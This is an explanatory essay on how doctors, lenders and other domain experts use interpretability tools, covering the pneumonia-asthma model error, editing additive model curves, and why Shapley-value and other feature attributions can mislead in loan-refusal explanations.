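# How domain experts use interpretability to test what a trained model has learned

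## Models, hypotheses and the tools that test them

Interpretability is the study of what a trained machine learning model has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. A machine learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an X-ray or a loan application, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a credit score. Computer scientists developed most of the tools of interpretability, but doctors, biologists, chess grandmasters, mathematicians and other domain experts increasingly use them to test hypotheses about what a model has learned from its data. Sometimes they want to catch an error in the model, and sometimes they hope to learn something about their field that nobody knew before.

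Experts need such tests because nobody writes a trained model's rules into code that others can read, as programmers do with tax software. The model's builders choose a general form, often a neural network, which is a stack of simple calculations with adjustable numbers (weights) on the links between them. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights, example by example, until the outputs come close to the known answers. A large network can have hundreds of millions of weights, and whether one of them raises or lowers the output may depend on all the others. The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, quotes a builder of Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from hospital records: "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

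A model can score well on test data by relying on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but should not matter for the task. For example, a network can separate photographs of dogs from photographs of wolves by detecting snow in the background.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

School grades make a convenient example. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, use records from Portuguese schools with 32 attributes per pupil, among them age, parents' education, and grades in Portuguese and in maths on a scale from 0 to 20. Suppose a model predicts the maths grade from everything else. Someone who has studied the model might then assert any of the following:

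- The model relies on the Portuguese grade.
- Pupils with higher Portuguese grades tend to have higher maths grades.
- Getting better at Portuguese makes pupils better at maths.

A claim that a model relies on a feature is a claim about the model, so researchers can test it just by running the model. For example, they can change the Portuguese grade in the input, keep everything else the same, and check whether the prediction changes. A model can rely on the grade even if it predicts poorly.

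A claim about association is a claim about the world, so it needs data from enough pupils in the population in question. In the simplest fit that Freiesleben and colleagues report, each extra point in Portuguese was associated with an extra 0.77 points in maths (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91).

A causal claim is also about the world, but it is harder to establish because it concerns what would happen if someone intervened. A school could give extra Portuguese lessons to a randomly chosen half of its pupils and compare the two groups' maths grades a year later. Without such an experiment, or strong assumptions in its place, diligence or helpful parents could explain pupils' grades in both subjects.

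In practice, one of these claims can be true while another is false. A model may ignore the Portuguese grade despite a strong association, because another input variable carries the same information. It may also rely on the grade because of a quirk in one school's records. The three claims are easy to confuse because a single curve of predicted maths grade against Portuguese grade can seem to illustrate them all.

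How the investigator should draw that curve depends on the aim. To learn what the model relies on, the investigator can give it data for a pupil with top marks in Portuguese and very low marks in every other subject, even if no such pupil exists. To learn about real pupils, the investigator should average only over combinations that occur. Freiesleben and colleagues call the first aim model audit and the second scientific inference, and they attribute much of the dispute over interpretability tools to people confusing the two.

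### The tools

*Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) divides the tools into those used while building a model and those used afterwards. Transparent models belong to the first group. Their form is simple enough for a person to read, such as a short list of rules or a sum with one term per input variable. Doctors who read one such model found that it predicted lower risk for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Transparent models can be less accurate on complicated data, and even a rule list is hardly readable when it has thousands of entries.

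The other tools work on a model that has already been trained. An attribution divides the model's output for one case among its input variables, relative to a baseline, a reference input such as an average pupil. For an image, the usual display is a saliency map, a heat map over the pixels.

To find a counterfactual input, the investigator looks for the smallest change to a case that alters the model's output, such as the rise in one grade that would turn a predicted fail into a predicted pass. For photographs or scans, a second program can generate the altered version, called a counterfactual image.

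A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a named property, such as a patient's age, from a network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it. A concept vector is a direction in the space of activations that represents a concept.

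A sparse autoencoder helps when researchers don't know which properties to look for. It is a second network that represents the model's activations using a few active units out of many, in the hope that each unit has one meaning. Researchers call these units learned features and name each one after the inputs that activate it.

An intervention is a change to an input or to activations, made to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. It gives the most direct evidence for a claim about the model, but it can also mislead. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that an artificial change can push a network into states it never reaches by itself, and that different choices of altered input can give different answers.

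### How a good test runs

A tool's first result is only a hypothesis. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and picks the masculine *el doctor*, although the English doesn't specify the doctor's sex. An investigator finds a unit in the network that is active whenever the model produces the masculine form, and suspects that the unit responds to the profession, which would be a bias. But if every doctor in the training texts were a man and every man a doctor, the evidence would fit "responds to men" just as well as "responds to doctors".

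To tell whether a unit responds to doctors or to men, the investigator first has to state a hypothesis specific enough to test, such as that the unit is active if and only if the sentence mentions a doctor. If so, the unit should be active for a woman doctor and inactive for a male gardener, whereas a unit that responds to men would show the reverse.

The investigator then runs a control, a comparison that shows what result the tool would give if the hypothesis were false. The control can be the same analysis run on an untrained network or with scrambled labels. If a "doctor unit" turns up there as well, it is a product of the tool. Next, the investigator switches the unit off and checks whether the masculine form disappears and whether the rest of the translation stays intact.

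The last step is to test the hypothesis outside the model, or at least on new data rather than the data that suggested it. A claim about the model should hold on new kinds of input, while a claim about the world has to be tested with new patients, a laboratory experiment or a proof.

Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation should be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could show it to be wrong; reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism appears again across runs and under small disturbances; and predictive, meaning that an investigator can use it to predict what will happen in untried conditions. They grade four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. Probing meets only the standard of reproducibility. Concept bottleneck models, which route every prediction through concepts that experts have named, meet only that of falsifiability. Sparse autoencoders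 fail on reproducibility, and attention maps, which display how strongly a language model links one word to another, fail on all three. These grades are a judgement on the literature, not an experimental result, but some of the cases behind them are concrete. In one, researchers found a feature for refusing requests by giving a language model chat-style text, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

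Published work shows the same weakness. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of one mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications and failed results at any time, and where checks that prove useful become guidelines.

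Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that interpretability mostly describes a finished model after the fact, and often only one model. Their standard for prediction is Darwin, who in 1862 saw an orchid with a nectar spur almost 30 centimetres long and predicted a moth with a tongue to match. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. Interpretability findings can change with the random numbers that start a training run, and two sparse autoencoders with different random starts can learn different features. How much this matters depends on the claim. A hospital auditing the one model it uses needs to know what that model learned, including what it learned by chance, while a biologist who infers a rule of DNA binding from a network should expect to find the same rule after training a second one.

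### From the model to its subject

It remains unclear when researchers can also learn about pupils, diseases or proteins from a correct interpretation of a model. Freiesleben and colleagues give a procedure for claims of association. Their imagined researcher replaces the straight-line fit with a small neural network that uses every attribute, and the average squared error on unseen pupils falls from 16.0 to 8.9. The network predicts better, but none of its weights corresponds to the 0.77 in the straight-line fit.

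So she examines the model as a whole. She restates her question precisely as what maths grade to expect given only the Portuguese grade, and checks that a perfect predictor could help answer it. She then averages the network's predictions over pupils with each Portuguese grade. Some grades are rare, so she adds copies of the records with the Portuguese grade shifted by up to three points either way, judging that teachers' marking varies by about that much. The relationship is well supported for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17. Outside that range, the error bands are too wide to draw a conclusion. The bands also depend on an untestable assumption about the training procedure.

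Models of this kind learn associations, so even a perfect result here would not establish a cause unless special conditions held. Murdoch and colleagues likewise argue that interpretability can suggest causes, which experiments must then confirm. They also distinguish two sources of error, the model and its interpretation. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data, and descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model learned. Claims about the world require both, but descriptive accuracy is enough for claims about the model.

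Sullivan adds a further condition, which is evidence connecting the model to its subject. She argues that understanding is usually limited by a lack of this evidence, which she calls link uncertainty, and seldom by the model's opacity. In her first example, the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The coins ended up segregated. This shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, but only evidence about real residents can show that they did. Knowing the details of the model's computer code doesn't help with that.

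She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises melanoma in photographs of moles. Dermatologists already know that the look of a mole bears on cancer, so the network can help a doctor explain why a mole needs a biopsy. Deep Patient has weaker support. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its builders suspected this was because routine check-ups include the test for it, so having had the test didn't distinguish one patient from another. If so, part of what the network tracks is doctors' decisions to order tests. The third network, which guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, has the weakest support. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it correctly identified which man was gay 91% of the time. For women, the figure was 83%. Its builders took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although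 many of the cues were grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

The comparison is persuasive that a missing link is dangerous, but less persuasive that opacity is harmless. The melanoma network is safe to learn from largely because dermatologists had already established the link between a lesion's appearance and melanoma. Where no such link is known, researchers must find out which pattern the network uses before they can look for it in the world, and Sullivan herself relies on saliency maps to weed out networks that use a proxy. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, say that physicists must understand something of a model's structure before they can map it onto physics. Philosophical debate continues over how to classify scientific machine learning models. Sullivan, in *Do ML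 models represent their targets?*, groups them with highly idealised toy models, whereas Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats them as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without deriving them from a deeper theory.

### Who does the testing

The people who can run interpretability tools often cannot judge the results. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, in fields including banking, healthcare and manufacturing, and identified three roles. Builders design and train the model. Consumers use its output to make decisions. Breakers, typically doctors, business analysts or auditors, know the subject, the product or the law well enough to see where the model goes wrong, but often are not experts in machine learning.

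Breakers start work before there is a model. Bank analysts, for example, review the candidate input variables with the builders and remove those that make no sense. Later, breakers supply test cases, which are inputs whose correct output they know. A physician who works on models of hospital mortality described feedback meetings about every three weeks and a search for "catastrophic misclassification", where a model with excellent average accuracy labels a critically ill patient as safe. A consultant reads the list of variables in order of importance. The top ones tend to be banal, and the interesting ones start around fifth or sixth place.

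The interviewees had also encountered the problem of reproducibility. One data scientist in finance tried LIME, a popular attribution method, and got very different results from run to run. SHAP, another attribution method, gave more consistent results, but the data scientist was not ready to call them good enough.

Some companies built models mainly to learn from them, which makes the three claims harder to tell apart. A data scientist at a social media company was careful to say only that certain factors "correlate" with users coming back. Another, who works on oil pumps, hoped to learn which factor had made a pump fail so as to prevent the next failure, but that requires a claim about cause, which the model alone cannot support.

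Seventeen of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine learning engineers, and Hong and colleagues found them through acquaintances and referrals, so what the study reports about subject experts comes mostly from their colleagues. The study also describes what people do with interpretations without checking whether the interpretations were right. This omission matters because nearly all the interviewees wanted interpretability partly to win trust, from compliance departments and managers as much as from users. One interviewee, who studies how people use such products, worried that colleagues see others trusting a system, build on top of it, and end up with "layered assumptions on top of assumptions".

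## How doctors found the asthma error in a pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, computer scientists and doctors in the United States set out to learn which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper and colleagues, 1997) reports that pneumonia affected more than 3 million Americans a year and led to over 900,000 hospital admissions in 1987. Treating low-risk patients at home saves money. It can also be safer, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

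The group had records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from 78 hospitals in 23 states. Each record held 46 input variables, such as age, history of asthma, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. Of the patients, 1,542 (10.86%) had died. Cooper and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients to predict who would die, then tested them on the other 4,352.

The most accurate models were neural networks. The project also tried rule learning. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) used it to look for patients who could safely stay at home, in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. The rules were less accurate than the networks, but people could read them. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

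Doctors would expect asthma to increase the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. The paper gives no treatment figures to support this. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), which Caruana co-wrote, is more cautious. It says researchers suspect this explanation, and adds that asthmatic patients may have received care earlier.

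The group then decided against using the neural networks on patients. Nobody had seen the asthma rule inside a network, but the group reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the pattern, the networks surely had too. They could have fixed that one error, for example by removing the asthma variable and retraining, but they worried about errors they didn't know about. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The group chose logistic regression instead, which uses a weighted sum of the input variables. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that anyone could find and change.

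### A model made of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same data with a generalised additive model, which replaces each weight of logistic regression with a curve. They also added terms for pairs of input variables. If p is the predicted probability of death, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of dying. On the right, β₀ is a constant that sets the baseline risk. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input variable, such as age, and gives the points to add or subtract at each value. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of variables, such as age and cancer, and a heat map can display it.

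The training procedure builds the curves out of very small decision trees. Each tree cuts the range of one variable at a few places and assigns each piece a number that reduces the remaining error. The procedure cycles through the variables many times, adding a tree for one variable at a time. The age curve is the sum of all the age trees, which is why these curves have steps. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the results, and used the spread among the 100 versions to get error bars. They then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error each could explain, and kept ten.

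A doctor reads the result one graph at a time. The age curve is flat at −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds a point or more, which more than doubles the odds of death. The shapes of some graphs reflect how the data were recorded more than they reflect the disease. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found that the data had no patients with recorded rates in that range. Hospital staff had apparently counted every such rate as normal, and the database recorded it as zero.

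An invented patient with a baseline risk of 10% has odds of death of 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111, and log odds of −2.197. Adding an asthma term of −0.4 gives −2.597, which converts back to a predicted risk of 1 / (1 + e^2.597), or about 6.9%. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimates a smaller effect from these data. It finds that a history of asthma goes with 20% lower odds of death, which would take a 10% risk to about 8.2%.

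Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Random forests and LogitBoost are the black-box models in the comparison because each combines too many decision trees for anyone to read.

| Model | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
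| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.8542 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.8576 |

The order of these scores means little. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) repeated such a comparison on five random splits of the pneumonia data. A single method's scores typically varied by 0.005 to 0.009 from split to split, about as much as the gaps between the better methods. Still, the readable model was no worse than the black boxes. The table doesn't include a neural network, despite their importance to this history, but Lengerich and colleagues later found additive models comparable to neural networks in accuracy.

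### Why a true pattern was dangerous

Suppose a hospital sends home every pneumonia patient whose predicted risk is below 8%. It would send home the invented patient, whose predicted risk is 6.9%. But that prediction is based on asthmatic patients who mostly received intensive care, which this patient would not get at home.

The asthma pattern accurately describes what the model learned and an association among patients in these hospitals, but it fails as a causal claim, which is what a doctor needs to decide on hospital treatment. The doctor wants to know what would happen to this patient without hospital treatment, while the data record what happened to earlier patients who received it. Lengerich and colleagues call the risk without treatment "underlying risk" and the risk with treatment "effective risk". To measure underlying risk directly, researchers would have to withhold care from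 some patients at random, which is usually unethical.

Ordinary testing can't catch the error. The test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care as the training patients, so a model that scores asthma as protective predicts their deaths better than one that doesn't. In a 2017 lecture, Caruana said that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, would not be safe to use unless a human expert could first understand and edit it.

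### How doctors decide whether to edit a curve

An additive model is easy to edit because its terms are separate. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower predictions on average. For asthma, Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Redrawing is closer to what doctors believe, but someone has to choose the size of the increase, because it can't be estimated from data on treated patients.

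Wang and colleagues built a tool called GAM Changer that lets doctors make such edits without writing code. A user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line through it, or force it to keep rising. The tool immediately recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients and for those affected by the edit, and shows which groups the affected patients tend to belong to. It also logs every edit with a reason, and the user must confirm each one before saving.

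With a physician advising, the team used it to edit the pneumonia model. They set the effect of asthma to zero, which they call conservative because asthma may actually increase risk. They also found that predicted risk dropped sharply for patients over 100, to about the level of people 30 years younger. The drop could be noise, since few patients were that old, or people who live that long might be more robust. The physicians reasoned that, without strong evidence of greater robustness, a low score could deprive very old people of care, so the team raised their predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients. This edit affected 28 patients in the sample, disproportionately women, and changed two correct predictions of survival into incorrect predictions of death. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004.

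A physician faced similar choices when editing a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 children at a large hospital, and the label was whether a child had received treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk dipped at temperatures of 103–104°F. The physician flattened the dip, suspecting that doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked and so started treatment too late for it to be counted. For fast breathing, the physician made the smallest change that would keep the curve rising, because a straight line, though tidier, would have erased a plateau where many children have asthma or bronchiolitis and no sepsis. The physician gave very low blood pressure readings a high risk even though they were probably measurement errors, because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues note that false alarms are the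 greater danger in prostate cancer screening, so edits there would err toward lower predicted risk.

These decisions depend on physiology, the number of patients behind a section of the curve, and which mistake would do more harm, but none of these considerations tests the edited model. One data scientist who tried the tool worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want", and Wang and colleagues concede that their safeguards can't rule this out. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance over time. Such a study could show whether the edits help patients, which researchers can't learn from the model's accuracy on old records.

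Some odd curves are also worth investigating before anyone smooths them. Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, like asthma, appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspected the same cause as for asthma, but recommended checking first. Risk also jumped at about age 86. They thought this might be an artefact, or that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. Wang and colleagues later smoothed the jump so that patients just below that age would not miss care. If doctors do treat patients over 85 differently, smoothing the curve makes the model safer but hides a problem with the hospital's care.

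### Jumps at round numbers

Lengerich and colleagues look for that kind of problem. They reason that round numbers have no biological significance, so the risk of an untreated illness should change smoothly as a blood test result gets worse. But doctors often start treatment at a memorable threshold. If the treatment works, patients just above the threshold do better than those just below it, and the risk curve drops suddenly. When doctors follow the threshold loosely, the drop spreads out into a hump. Either shape suggests that some patients below the threshold would have benefited from treatment too.

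To find sudden jumps, the researchers replace each step in a curve with a slope and calculate how much worse the curve then fits the recorded deaths. To find humps, they search for places where a rising curve starts to fall. They ignore valleys, since a valley usually marks the healthy range. In the pneumonia data, risk jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. Risk was lower for patients with creatinine above 5 mg/dL, even though creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail.

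The steps may come from the method, because the curves are made of trees, which can only produce steps. Chang and colleagues had already shown that the method affects the curves when they fitted additive models to ten datasets with several algorithms. Four of the algorithms produced different curves, although their average AUCs differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. On records of criminal defendants in Florida, one model showed no effect of race on reoffending and another showed a strong effect.

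They reply that models shouldn't be chosen by accuracy, and that tree-based models are the most trustworthy overall because they reveal features of the data that smoother methods blur. In a set of intensive care records, for instance, somebody had filled in missing values of an oxygen measure with the average, 332. Doctors seldom order that test for healthier patients, so the risk dropped sharply at exactly 332. The tree-based model captured the drop, while a model built from smooth curves missed it and distorted the risk for patients with nearby values.

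That reply works for the filled-in values, but less well for treatment thresholds. In what amounts to a control, Chang and colleagues kept the real patients' measurements but generated artificial outcomes from a model whose blood pressure curve was smooth. The tree-based models still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, two of the places where the researchers had seen signs of treatment thresholds in the real data. A jump at a round number is therefore weak evidence of a treatment threshold by itself. The asthma finding has stronger evidence behind it, because a rule learner, logistic regression and an additive model all gave the same direction of effect, and Lengerich and colleagues report that the finding does not depend on the kind of model used.

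Better evidence for the thresholds comes from records of the treatments doctors gave. Lengerich and colleagues used such records from 76,540 hospitalisations in MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital. Risk was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply at severely elevated levels. The use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. The risk from high blood sodium began to fall at 150 mEq/L, where doctors gave more water and electrolytes. In older records from the same hospital, risk jumped at ages 50, 55, 60 and 80. The first three jumps later smoothed out, but the one at 80 remained.

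These matches make treatment a plausible cause of the humps, but they don't establish that earlier dialysis would save patients with moderately high creatinine. The patients who received dialysis may have differed from the others in ways nobody recorded. Lengerich and colleagues call for prospective studies in a range of medical settings. These would follow new patients and could test whether moving a treatment threshold changes who survives.

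## What an explanation of a refused loan establishes

The doctors who edited the pneumonia model could see every curve in it, but a loan applicant usually learns only the decision. The law in both the United States and the European Union gives refused applicants a right to some kind of explanation. A lender whose scoring model is too complicated to read needs an interpretability tool to find that explanation. Attributions are a natural choice because they rank the input variables.

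### What lenders must tell applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing a loan. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough, according to the passage of the regulation quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that lenders must disclose the principal reasons and that more than four are unlikely to help. The commentary also requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see how a factor such as "age of automobile" relates to creditworthiness. But it doesn't require the lender to explain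 how or why a factor counted, so a notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars that addressed lenders' use of complicated models, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders who use artificial intelligence not to pick reasons from the CFPB's sample checklist unless those reasons were specific and accurate. The regulation and the commentary still apply, so lenders must still give accurate reasons. A new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices.

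In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The leading case began in Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", according to the judgment as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which weighs the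 competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

Article 86 of the European Union's *AI Act* gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a second right, to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

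According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed the chapter sections that classify and regulate high-risk systems. For credit scoring, those sections apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so on its face it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply to credit scoring yet. An applicant who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 is therefore likely to face a dispute over whether it applies.

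### How a Shapley value divides a score

Suppose a lender's model uses only two facts about an applicant, and the lender refuses any loan above 35 risk points.

| Applicant's problems | Risk points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10 | Approved |
| High card balance only | 20 | Approved |
| Short credit history only | 30 | Approved |
| Both | 60 | Refused |

An applicant with both problems scores 50 points more than someone with neither. To divide the 50 points between the problems, the lender could start from the person with neither and change one fact at a time. Changing the history first adds 20 points (from 10 to 30), and changing the balance then adds 30. In the opposite order, the balance adds 10 and the history adds 40. The order matters because the two problems together add more than the sum of what each adds alone.

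The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average over all possible orders. History gets (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points and balance gets (30 + 10) / 2 = 20. For a model with n input variables, the Shapley value of variable j is:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of variables that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of variables in the set. The term v(S) is the model's output when the variables in S have the applicant's values and all others have the baseline's values. If the baseline is a group of people, v(S) is the average output over the group. The second bracket is the number of points j adds once the variables in S have changed. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the variables in which exactly the variables in S come before j.

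The attribution method SHAP is based on Shapley values. Twenty variables can form more than a million sets, so software often estimates the values from a sample of those sets.

In the example, 20 of the 50 points arise only when both problems occur. The Shapley value assigns 10 of them to each problem. This is a reasonable convention, but nothing inside the model corresponds to that split.

### How the baseline changes the main reason

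The same applicant can also be compared with people who have a short history but no high balance. These people score 30, so there are 30 points to divide. The applicant's history is the same as theirs, so changing it adds nothing in either order. History therefore gets 0 points and balance gets all 30.

The main reason for the refusal is the short credit history with the first baseline and the card balance with the second. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why the applicant scored worse than people with neither problem, and the second why the applicant scored worse than approved applicants who also had a short history.

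US lenders have this choice in practice. For scoring systems, the CFPB accepts comparing the applicant, factor by factor, either with people whose total was at or slightly above the passing score or with all applicants. If the invented lender applies the first method to Shapley values, the people who only just passed are those with a short history and 30 points, so the main reason is the balance. Now suppose that 70% of all applicants have neither problem and 10% fall into each of the other three groups. Comparing the applicant with all applicants then gives history 25 points and balance 17, so the main reason is the history.

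When a model has 20 variables and the notice has room for four, the baseline can determine which reasons the applicant sees. If the model had only two variables, the notice would probably list both regardless of the baseline.

Neither attribution shows the applicant how to get the loan. The score would be 20 with a longer history and the same balance, or 30 with a lower balance and the same history, and either change would be enough for approval. The second attribution is especially easy to misread because it assigns history zero points even though a longer history would have reversed the decision.

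### When methods disagree

Lenders can also choose among attribution methods, which often give different results for the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly use such methods. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a loan refusal for which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

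The interviewees cared about which variables ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. They didn't mind that the numbers differed, because the methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' concerns into six measures of agreement and applied them to six methods. Two of the methods, LIME and a version of SHAP, change the inputs and observe the output. The other four use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly.

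The data included 4,937 criminal defendants, described by seven variables, and 1,000 German loan applicants, described by 20. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the variables in roughly opposite orders (the rank correlation was negative). Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data. The researchers suggest that this may be because more variables allow more rankings.

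Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Gradient × Input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the case. But methods from one pair disagreed strongly with methods from the other. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is near the case, while the second also accounts for how far the case is from a baseline. A variable can therefore score high on one method and low on another without either being wrong.

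That defence works only if users know which question they are asking, and the second half of the study suggests that many don't. The researchers showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of conflicting explanations for the same defendant and asked which they would rely on. Some chose a method because its theory seemed better or its paper was more recent. Others chose the explanation that matched their intuition, which is a poor way to find out whether a model has learned something unexpected. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two proposed measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

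*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, and treats the amount of disagreement as a setting that the builder can control. The lender would then have fewer conflicting explanations, but the applicant still couldn't conclude from the agreement that either change would have won approval.

### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem goes deeper than the choice of baseline. Their theorem concerns attribution methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients share:

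- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is just a sum of separate functions, one per variable, each variable gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Suppose the card balance is an amount in dollars and is the model's only input. The applicant owes $5,000 and scores 60. The baseline is a person who owes nothing and scores 10. By completeness, the balance must get an attribution of 50 points. Two different models could fit these facts. In the first, risk rises steadily with the balance. In the second, it climbs to 70 at $4,000 and then falls to 60 at $5,000. If the applicant pays off $500, the score drops to 55 in the first model and rises to 65 in the second. The attribution is 50 in both cases, so nobody can use it to tell which model the lender has.

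The general proof is similar. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, some model has exactly that behaviour and that attribution, provided it can bend freely elsewhere. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

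The theorem then considers any rule for deciding between two hypotheses about the model from the attribution alone, such as "risk rises with the balance here" and "risk falls with the balance here". Specificity is the rule's chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is its chance of being right when the second is true. Each is the chance for the least favourable model. The result is:

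specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so it reaches this limit. The same holds for testing whether the model responds to a variable at all.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, because a worst case over all possible models may seem remote from the model a bank uses. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and sampled 20 test cases. For each case they moved one variable at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably, and on images every method was close to guessing.

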